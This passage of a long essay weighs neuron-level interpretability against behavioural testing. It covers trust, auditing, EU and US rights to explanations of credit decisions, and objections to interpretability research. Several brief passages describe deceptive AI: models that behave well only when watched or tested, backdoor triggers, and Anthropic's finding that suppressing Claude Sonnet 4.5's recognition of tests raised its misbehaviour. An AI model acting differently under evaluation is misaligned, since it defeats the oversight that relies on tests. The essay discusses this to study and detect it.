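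The score depended heavily on using extreme cases. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the photographs that activated a unit most with ones around the 99th percentile of its activations, which is still very high. Accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial images it fell almost to chance. A doctor who learned a neuron's meaning from its strongest examples would probably be even worse at predicting its response to an ordinary patient.

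These experiments predate the 2026 work on cleaner neurons. The same prediction task would be a good independent check on Cammarata's own ratings of his retrained InceptionV1.

None of the three studies had people accept or reject a network's advice. OpenAI, Transluce and Goodfire likewise scored their neuron descriptions by how well they predict activations or restore a network's performance. The best evidence for neuron labels therefore doesn't show how they affect people's reliance on a network, and any forecast of their effect on doctors has to be based on experiments with other kinds of explanation. To test this effect directly, researchers could randomly give some doctors only a model's advice and others the same advice with the labels of the neurons that most affected it. They would count how much right and wrong advice each group accepts, then repeat the experiment after secretly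 making the model worse.

### The case for trusting behaviour

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that people don't need to understand how a model works, only how it behaves. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop. Some philosophers and doctors have made similar arguments about medical AI.

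Shen's argument starts from the view that a model is a tool that turns inputs into outputs. If one counts any random numbers it uses as part of the input, the same input always gives the same output. Trusting the model then means expecting its outputs to meet some standard on some kind of input. In Shen's notation, the trust a person should have is

P(the model keeps the contract | B)

where B is all the person's evidence about the model's behaviour. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. A test score on held-back patients is one example, and a mathematical proof that rotating an image cannot change the output is another.

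Shen then compares levels of access. Some people do not know that a model is making decisions about them. Others know, but can run it only in a limited way. Developers can usually run it as often as they like, and a few people can also look inside. Anyone who can run the model on any data can measure whether it meets the contract, so Shen concludes that this level of access is enough without looking inside.

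Shen also argues that looking inside a model is not enough for many real problems. Programmers still test a complicated program after reading it, and regulators want drug trials however convincing the theory behind the drug. Some programs have behaviour that nobody can work out without running them. Shen cites evidence that people are worse at correcting the mistakes of interpretable models, and adds that an explanation creates a second trust problem, because someone has to check that it is right.

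Shen is more cautious in the body of the paper than in its subtitle, which describes black-box interaction as "necessary and sufficient". Shen accepts that internal knowledge may be enough for a simple model with a simple contract, and that testing may take enormous effort. Running a model also shows people only its outputs. To judge whether those are right, people need correct answers to compare them with and a clear idea of what counts as success, which is hard to define for a contract such as "treat applicants fairly".

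Black-box testing can reveal more than its critics often suggest. A researcher could have looked for the asthma rule in the pneumonia networks of the 1990s by entering the same patient with and without asthma and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Varying each of the 46 features, or even all 1,035 pairs, would take little work. A doctor would still have to recognise that the result was dangerous, but the same would be true if someone found an asthma neuron.

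### Rare failures and changed conditions

As with the paired loan applications, the tester has to think of what to vary, which is harder when inputs have no fixed list of features. A hospital marking on an X-ray isn't listed as a feature, for example, and a prompt can contain any sequence of words.

Random testing is a weak substitute when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even those tests may never include the phrase that triggers a backdoor, whereas Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons can reveal the backdoor without the phrase.

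The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. According to Jacovi and Miller, any trust based on a model's record requires test cases that represent future cases, conditions that don't change much, and a score that measures what the contract promises. A long record at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another with different scanners. Finding a neuron that responds to hospital markings would give people a reason to expect failure there before any patient was harmed.

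Shen concedes that interpretability can work with little data and with vaguely defined contracts, and that it is especially useful for finding failures. In Shen's example, an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon. Anyone who learns this can predict that the classifier will make mistakes on sauce without spoons and on spoons without sauce. Shen adds that dozens of reassuring discoveries about a model's reasoning would not establish that it will perform well.

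The reply therefore rebuts the claim that testing makes interpretability unnecessary, but it does not show that interpretability can replace testing. Neuron labels can miss rare cases too, so the methods work best together. An engineer can use a suspicious neuron to choose which inputs to try, then run the model on them to check whether the suspicion was right.

### Relying on someone who has inspected the model

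Most people affected by a model cannot run it at will or look inside it, but they can rely on someone who has done so. Jacovi and Miller call this trust by proxy. An expert's opinion of a model can give non-experts grounds to trust it, even if the expert has nothing at stake in its decisions. Shen recommends a similar division of labour, in which developers prepare the evidence and users judge it, as lawyers and juries do.

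The most realistic way for neuron-level explanations to affect a doctor's trust is probably through an auditor, who would use neuron labels to look for faults, test any they suspect, and report the results. The doctor would never see the labels and would not have to interpret them while treating a patient.

If an audit report states only that a model passed, doctors may accept all its advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong. A report that describes where the model fails can help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and that 200 of the patients' images come from portable scanners, where the model is wrong 120 times. An auditor traces the errors to a neuron that responds to the scanners' markings, and the hospital tells its doctors to ignore the model on those images. Suppose the doctors are right about 160 of these 200 patients by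 themselves. If they follow the model on the other 800, where it is right 720 times, they make 880 correct decisions in total, or 88%, compared with 80% for the model alone.

Delegation also means the doctor has to trust another person. Shen points out that a developer and a user may agree that a model is accurate but disagree about whether it is fair, because they have seen different evidence. They may also have conflicting interests. Shen compares this to one country being confident that another's nuclear weapons work but not trusting how it will use them. A hospital has similar reasons to ask who pays the auditor and whether the auditor could examine the model's weights.

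Even expert auditors can be falsely confident. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which even data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models when using interpretability tools. In Borowski and colleagues' study, experienced participants were no better than novices at predicting a unit's response.

Jacovi and Miller leave what makes an expert trustworthy to research on trust between people, but their test for warranted trust is easy to adapt. A hospital could give an auditor two versions of a model, one with a planted fault, and see whether the auditor's verdicts differ. It could then check whether its doctors rely less on the version the auditor rated lower.

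## What accountability requires of an explanation

A person can demand an explanation for a decision only if someone is obliged to give one. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what the agency had to tell her.

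Accountability has five parts: who must answer, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence. An explanation of a model contributes to only some of them.

| Part | In the Austrian case | What an explanation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The credit agency | Nothing; the law assigns the duty |
| To whom | The woman, the data protection authority and the courts | Nothing |
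| For what | How the agency rated her | Which data and rules produced the rating |
| By what standard | EU data protection law | Evidence of whether the agency met the standard |
| With what consequence | A court order to explain | Evidence of what to correct |

*Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) defines accountability more narrowly, as the ability to find out whether an AI system behaves as promised. One has to know this before blaming anyone. One way to find out is to inspect the trained model, which includes explaining its neurons. Other ways are to publish the data and code, build a readable model, measure results before and after release, or design the model so that it must have a certain property. For example, engineers can build a credit model in which a higher income always raises the score if nothing else changes. An applicant can rely on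 that guarantee without understanding the model.

All these methods need a standard to check the network against. Kim and Doshi-Velez write that deciding what counts as safe or fair is a moral decision for the public and its representatives, not for technologists. If nobody has decided whether a lender may count a career break against an applicant, even a perfect explanation of the neuron that detects career breaks can't show that the lender did wrong.

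### An explanation that someone can dispute

In 2016, when the EU had just adopted rules allowing people to contest automated decisions, Lipton argued that a useful explanation under such rules must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions. It must also offer a natural way to contest those propositions and change the decision if they are false. He said that published work neglected contestability, and gave this as an example of how poorly most interpretability methods fitted the problems people had in practice.

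For accountability, it matters who can show that a claim is false. Anyone with the employment contract can check the statement "You have worked for your employer for seven months". Testing "Neuron 1,207 lowered your score" requires the network's weights, the exact input and the skill to run an ablation, so a neuron label can meet a scientist's standard of testability and still give the applicant nothing to dispute.

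Lipton's other condition depends mostly on the institution. Someone at the bank must have the authority to look at the evidence, correct the record and reverse the refusal. Without such a person, the applicant can't change the decision, even if a better explanation helps them understand it.

Lipton also warned that people may, deliberately or not, optimise explanations to be plausible instead of true. As an example from human decisions, he cited findings by journalists and social scientists that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. A lender could similarly try several explanation methods and keep the one that drew the fewest complaints.

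### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The person also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

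The Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, got very little information of that kind. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019, but the Vienna authority that had to enforce the ruling decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK then went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed to know. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these answers.

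That court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges suggested that an explanation could be clear enough if it told CK how far the result would have changed with different data about her.

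A list of neurons and their activations would probably fail for the same reason as the formula. But the words "actually applied" set a demanding standard of faithfulness. A plausible explanation isn't enough, so engineers at a lender that uses a deep network have to find out which data affected the result. They might use ablation or attribution, or simply run the network again on altered applications.

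Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. This kind of review would suit evidence about neurons, because a regulator could examine the network in confidence while the applicant received an explanation in ordinary language.

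### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

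Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It should therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's advice, since the GDPR's rules concern solely automated decisions.

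For now, people can make little use of Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026 (Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision), but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define and govern this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides about the original proposal for this delay, explained that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect while no system legally counts as high-risk.

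Even after that date, the amended Act will generally cover a system that was already in use only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could therefore stay outside the Act for years, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

The text of Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation of the "main elements" could meet that aim if it includes the facts the lender relied on, but a general description of the model would not.

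### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a consumer's credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

According to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. This holds even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The regulation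 sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

A lender also cannot just tick the closest reason on a standard form. The CFPB gives the example of a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead the applicant about what was missing.

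The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Credit history | 12 | 13 | 17 |
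| Income | 24 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 61 | 74 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on time in the current job (6 points), then on debts (5). Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls furthest behind on debts (11 points), then on time in the job (8). The lender could truthfully list either factor first.

A deep network has no such column of points, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. A lender that uses one needs an attribution method to produce the reasons, and the choice of baseline affects the result, as it does with integrated gradients. The CFPB had published two circulars on the duty to give reasons, one specifically about complex algorithms, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The regulation and its commentary still require lenders to give the actual reasons, and the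 commentary makes no exception for complicated models.

These European and American rules require true statements about which facts affected the decision, and the EU rules also require true statements about the procedure that used those facts. None of them gives an applicant the right to an explanation of a model's internal mechanism.

### One refused loan, explained twice

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a deep network, which also gives the applicant 54 points. The lender's engineers could write an explanation like this:

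> Neuron 1,207, labelled "unsettled employment", had an activation of 2.8, compared with an average of 0.4. Holding it at its average would have raised the score from 54 to 59. Neuron 346, labelled "heavy existing debt", had an activation of 1.9, compared with an average of 0.7. Holding it at its average would have raised the score from 54 to 57.

Its customer service department could write this instead:

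> We refused your application because our records show that you started your current job seven months ago, did not work from 2019 to 2021, and owe €9,000. We would have approved the loan if you had been in your job for two years, if you had had no break in employment, or if you had owed €5,000 or less, with all other details unchanged. If our records are wrong, you can send us evidence, and a loan officer will reconsider your application.

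Suppose the applicant has worked for the same employer since 2022, but the employer changed its legal name seven months ago and the lender's records treat this as a new job. She can see the mistake at once from the customer service letter and send her contract. The loan officer can then correct the date and run the network again. Both accounts could be entirely true, but she would learn from the engineers' account only that something about her employment counted against her, not which record to challenge.

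The letter is better for her, but letters of this kind have their own weakness. To find a change that would have led to approval, the lender can look for an altered application x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 60

Here x is the real application, f is the network's score, and d measures how much the two applications differ. Somebody has to choose d, and there is no natural way to weigh a month of employment against a euro of debt. If d treats changes in debt as small, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant only that she would have got the loan if she had owed €4,000 less. She might then spend a year repaying debt without learning about the wrong date or the career break.

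The American rule against leaving out a principal reason protects her from this. But a lender could comply by writing only "length of employment", "break in employment" and "existing debts", and she would still not know how far she was from approval. The most useful letter for her would list all the principal reasons, the facts behind them and what would have changed the result. It should also give a date, because the answer may no longer hold once the lender retrains the network.

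If the dispute reaches a court, the judges need to know whether the stated reasons were the ones the network applied and whether they were lawful. An expert could remove the career break from the application, run it through a saved copy of the network and see whether the score rises to 60. The engineers' account would add little to this test. It could help more if the application included a long personal letter that kept alluding to the career break, because the expert couldn't cleanly delete the break from the letter. Ablating the neurons that respond to the break might then give better evidence, provided the expert had checked their labels.

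A regulator is more interested in patterns across thousands of applicants. Kim and Doshi-Velez point out that monitoring a system's results can reveal many small disparities in loan decisions that people would miss if they inspected the model. But the people monitoring it must usually decide in advance which groups to compare, and the results don't show why a disparity exists. The engineers' account could suggest a comparison. If neuron 1,207 responds to parental leave as it does to frequent job changes, the regulator should compare parents who have recently returned to work with other applicants.

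The legal standard determines what the regulator can do about a disparity. Suppose the network treats men and women with the same employment history alike, but refuses more women because more of them have taken parental leave. Lawyers call this disparate impact. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the CFPB removed all references to this form of discrimination from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, though it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. The neuron, its label and its effect on women's scores would be the same before and after that date.

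The engineers' account would be most useful to the network's developer. Unlike the letter, it suggests that a new job and a career break lower the score through the same neuron. The developer could test this, then retrain the network to treat the two differently and check for other neurons with the same effect. But the account can't establish who is responsible. Although Shapley values could be used to divide the missing points among the neurons, the people who supplied the wrong date, set the threshold and approved the network for use should be held accountable.

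### Who can look inside

Examining neurons requires access to the network's weights. An applicant almost never has them, and the organisation that owes the explanation may not have them either. In CK's case, the phone company refused the contract, but a different company calculated the score. A bank that rents a language model over the internet is in a similar position. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, so a bank would be wise to secure the supplier's help by contract before it refuses an applicant.

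Auditors need money and skill as well as access. Transluce spent about $21,000 describing the neurons of one fairly small language model, an amount a national regulator could afford. But those descriptions were for general text, so an auditor would still have to test the relevant ones on loan applications. Most people couldn't do this work even if the weights were published, and Kim and Doshi-Velez note that releasing software can expose trade secrets. They see an advantage in methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, because outside agencies can use them with limited access.

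The party under investigation usually has the best access, so independent checks are necessary. In CK's case, for example, the agency gave her information suggesting that she had very good credit, but the assessment that led to her being refused the contract had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the agency's information was incorrect. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain any difference between the two results.

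An explanation can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe an experiment by Julius Adebayo and others on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. Many saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. People had not noticed this earlier, partly because the maps showed what they expected to see. A company could submit such a map to a regulator in good faith, and a convincing neuron label could mislead both in the same way.

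An auditor should confirm that the weights being examined are the ones used to make the decision, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with one recorded at the time. The auditor should also choose the test cases and repeat the most important ablations independently, because if the company chooses both the neurons and the examples, the auditor can only check that the company calculated its results correctly.

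European regulators have gained some of the powers this requires. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies that supply misleading information. The power to demand access and explanations seems broad enough to include neurons, though the law doesn't mention them. These powers don't extend to every lender. In its slides on the proposal, the Commission described the AI Office's role as covering systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others.

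### Evidence from inside the largest models

Developers of the most capable models already publish some evidence about their models' internals in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with the model's recognition that it was being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This is valuable evidence because it suggests that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is. But Anthropic chose the experiment and reported the result, and outsiders can't repeat it without the model's weights.

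American state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) do not require developers to publish this kind of evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers can meet these requirements without explaining any individual neurons. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which could give outsiders a reason to ask for internal evidence, depending on what the auditors have to verify. But the audits would examine how a developer manages the risks of its models, so a person whose bank had used one of those models to refuse a loan would still have to rely on credit and data protection law for an explanation.

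## Objections to interpretability as a goal, and the replies

Critics of interpretability mostly want the same things as its supporters, such as accurate diagnoses, fair lending and AI agents that don't break into other people's computers, but they doubt that explaining a model is a good way to get them. Some of their arguments apply to any explanation of any model, while the more recent ones concern the study of neurons and circuits in very large models.

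### What a claim of interpretability has to specify

One of the warnings at the end of Lipton's 2016 paper follows from his survey of what "interpretable" means. The word can refer to several properties, and a model can have one but lack another. Simply calling a model interpretable therefore gives a buyer or regulator no definite information.

Researchers can answer Lipton's warning by making specific claims. Goodfire's neuron descriptions, for example, recover 73% of the effect a perfect substitute would have, a claim that others can check and might find wrong. They can't check the claim "these neurons are interpretable" in the same way. Lipton's warning applies to careless papers, and the field can heed it without changing its goal.

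Lipton also argues that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks. A deep network usually works on raw data that a doctor understands, such as a patient's heart rate over time, while a linear model often needs specially constructed features to reach similar accuracy. A weight on "change in heart rate over six hours, divided by its usual variation" is much harder to understand than a weight on "heart rate". In earlier work on medical records, Lipton found that linear models came close to deep networks only with features that were hard to interpret. Linear models do keep an advantage in algorithmic transparency, which concerns training.

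A readable model can still have some of the problems people associate with black boxes. The credit-scoring company FICO chose a form of linear model partly because people could interpret it. One of the model's features is the debt ratio, the share of available credit a person is using. Someone who owes $3,000 on a limit of $6,000 has a ratio of 50%. If the bank raises the limit to $10,000, the ratio falls to 30%, although the person is no better able to repay. Knowing the weight on the debt ratio doesn't prevent people from lowering their ratio this way and may encourage them to do it.

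### Whether people meet the same standard

A popular argument against demanding explanations from models is that we let doctors and loan officers make decisions although nobody can read their brains. If it is inconsistent to hold models to a stricter standard, we should judge both models and people by their results.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, replies that people can explain their actions by drawing on what they know about society and the physical world. Every speaker at the conference he was addressing, he writes, could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to get them to California. Such explanations can be incomplete or dishonest, but few people, if any, think them worthless and never ask another person for a reason. A linear model is simple but gives no account of the processes in the world behind its predictions, whereas people are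 complex but can often give one.

Lipton's reply is a good answer to the claim that explanation is pointless because humans are opaque too, but it gives little support to research on neurons. The explanations he describes are about the world. For example, a woman refused a loan may want to know why seven months in a job suggests that she won't repay, and a loan officer can tell her without knowing how brains work.

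The contrast has also weakened since 2017, when Lipton asked how software that doesn't know what a loan is can decide who gets one. Language models can now discuss loans and give reasons in the same terms as a loan officer, but those reasons may not have produced the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the models' written reasoning did not show their bias. People also hide or misjudge their reasons, but there is reason to hold a model to a higher standard, because a bank may use the same one for every applicant, while a biased loan officer affects one office.

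Lipton's main complaint in 2017 was about researchers who invoke doctors' needs without asking them. He wanted researchers to find out what exactly doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether that is reasonable and feasible. He also observed that machine learning papers mentioned the European "right to explanation" in passing and cited the same paper about it. Later papers on neurons cited his essay in much the same passing way.

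Lipton was blunter in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions. He calls interpretability perhaps one of the most confused topics in machine learning and says that the economic role of its methods is often to placate a consumer. Melanie Mitchell, another contributor, considers interpretability essential for judging whether AI systems are robust and trustworthy. Both can be right, since Lipton is criticizing what researchers and companies have offered to meet the need Mitchell describes.

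### Other routes to the same ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a more general case in 2020, which Pedeferri (2021) summarises for a wider audience in *Against Interpretability*. Her central argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as good grounds for believing a model's output or assurance that it doesn't discriminate.
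2. They can often reach these ends without anything that resembles an interpretation of the model.
3. Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem therefore confuses one possible solution with the problem and draws attention away from other solutions.

A lender worried about discrimination, for example, can compare approval rates, submit matched applications or correct its training data. Some repairs that require access to a model's internals also support Krishnan, because they don't require neuron descriptions. Ghorbani and Zou made a face classifier much more accurate for Black women by deleting filters whose functions nobody had described. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the gaps in interview rates without explaining any neurons.

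The second premise has exceptions, because sometimes people want the explanation itself. The Austrian woman with the poor credit rating had a legal right to learn how the agency had reached it, and no statistic about the agency's overall fairness could have satisfied that right. When AI agents attack a company's computers, investigators want to know what led the agents to do it, which they can't learn by counting the attacks. Scientists who hope that a model has detected something new about a disease need to know what it detected.

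Not all of these exceptions require explaining neurons. The woman needed to know which facts counted against her, and investigators may get most of what they need from logs. Krishnan's argument still allows researchers to study neurons, but anyone who recommends doing so for a practical purpose should show that it serves that purpose better than the alternatives or finds something they miss.

### Effective treatments that nobody can explain

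In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London argued that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors rightly use some treatments whose mechanisms they don't understand, provided there is good evidence that the treatments work. If a diagnostic model is like such a treatment, doctors may use it when there is good evidence that it works. And if an interpretable model is less accurate, choosing it instead will harm patients.

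*Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, reviews this debate. It quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, whose example is electroconvulsive therapy, a highly effective treatment for severe depression that works for unknown reasons. It also reports that members of a citizens' jury were less likely to prefer interpretability to accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Lipton warned in 2016 that building transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term might hold back improvements in healthcare. He added that the demand for transparency might be only a concession to institutional bias against new methods.

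The comparison with treatments also sets a high standard of evidence. Doctors accept a treatment they can't explain because trials have shown that it helps patients. A high score on stored X-rays doesn't show what happens to patients when doctors use the model.

Even with good trials, knowing the mechanism has value. Kyunghyun Cho, another contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, regards interpretability as extremely useful but perhaps unnecessary. He notes that researchers who know how a drug works can better predict which patients it will help and under what conditions. This matters even more for models, because a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model that depends on one hospital's markings may fail at another. Grote similarly holds in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes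 it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients or to help doctors and models make good decisions together.

Another reply, based on the second purpose, is that patients benefit from a model's accuracy only through what doctors do with its advice. Suppose a black box is right about 92% of patients, a readable model about 88%, and doctors by themselves about 80%. Suppose also that doctors follow the black box for 60% of patients and the readable model for 95%, and are no better than chance at picking the cases where the model is right. The less accurate model then gives slightly better results, because doctors are right about 87.6% of patients with the readable model (0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 80) and 87.2% with the black box (0.60 × 92 + 0.40 × 80).

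That outcome depends on doctors following readable models much more often, which is doubtful. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's weights didn't follow its predictions more closely than others did. London's conclusion therefore holds up well for a model that has passed trials and works under stable conditions, but it is much weaker for one that is moved between hospitals without a new trial.

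### Readable models instead of explained ones

London assumes that readable models are less accurate. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that this is false for many important decisions, and concluded that people should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead.

She first argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs was misdescribed.

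Lipton's warning about plausible but misleading explanations supports her. In one of his examples, one model plays a game and a second learns to explain its moves by imitating explanations from human players. The second model is trained to sound like a human player, so its explanation may have little to do with why the first model moved. Another example is the saliency map, which describes only one exact image, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

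Rudin also argues that a readable model is often just as accurate as a black box when the data are a table of meaningful facts. Her example is a short rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. The additive pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is another example, since doctors could read and correct every term in it.

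This is a serious challenge to the usual introductions of neuron papers. The bail and loan decisions they mention are mostly based on a table of facts about a person, so explaining neurons is often the wrong remedy. A lender that replaces a scorecard with a deep network should first have to show that the network is meaningfully more accurate.

The argument is weaker for images and free text, because people have no short rule for reading an X-ray or answering a legal question. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind see some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

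Neuron descriptions also differ from the explanations that Rudin criticises most, because they describe parts of the model itself and researchers can test them by changing those parts. Her first premise still applies, since a short phrase can't capture everything a neuron does. A readable model also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the apartment study, seeing every weight made participants worse at noticing an obvious mistake.

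### Whether large models can be read from the bottom up

Since 2025, much of the argument has been about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer large models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticised it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Some critics of interpretability compare large models to the weather. Complex systems have patterns that are visible only at a larger scale, so meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere. These critics suspect that an AI's reasoning may not consist of steps a person could follow. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they took one parking space rather than the next.

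Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large for a paragraph to capture what it does. Its weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same work. A summary has to leave something out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

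The size argument makes it unlikely that anyone will find a short description of a whole model, but a single fault can still have one. A program with a million lines can crash because of one wrong sign, and an engineer can report the bug in a sentence without summarising the program. Similarly, "asthma lowers the risk" briefly describes what was wrong with the pneumonia models. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer when someone wants to vouch for a model, because the cases that a short description omits then matter most.

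Hendrycks and Hiscott's last argument is that the field has a poor record. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including feature visualisations and interpreting BERT neurons, whose meaning changed with the dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on mechanistic work.

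Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but other evidence supports him. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, a single direction calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite the field's years of work on them.

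### The case for urgency

A month before Hendrycks and Hiscott published their criticism, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that developers train large models without designing their internal mechanisms, so they can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour. Deception is a particular problem because a model may behave well whenever someone is watching. Amodei compares relying on behaviour alone to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027 and thought it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how it works.

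He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check that would reliably find many kinds of problem. He bet that it would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027. He cites as early evidence an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

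Most of this argument concerns the need for an MRI-like tool. That need doesn't make success more likely or favour studying neurons over other ways of looking inside a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison fits their own approach better.

Amodei also says that the law rules out opaque models for some uses, such as mortgage assessments. This is true only in a limited sense, because American lenders must give the real reasons for a refusal but don't have to explain how the model works internally.

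His point about deception has held up better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results show. Anyone who doubts mechanistic interpretability still has to explain how they would detect a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

### Judging interpretability by concrete tasks

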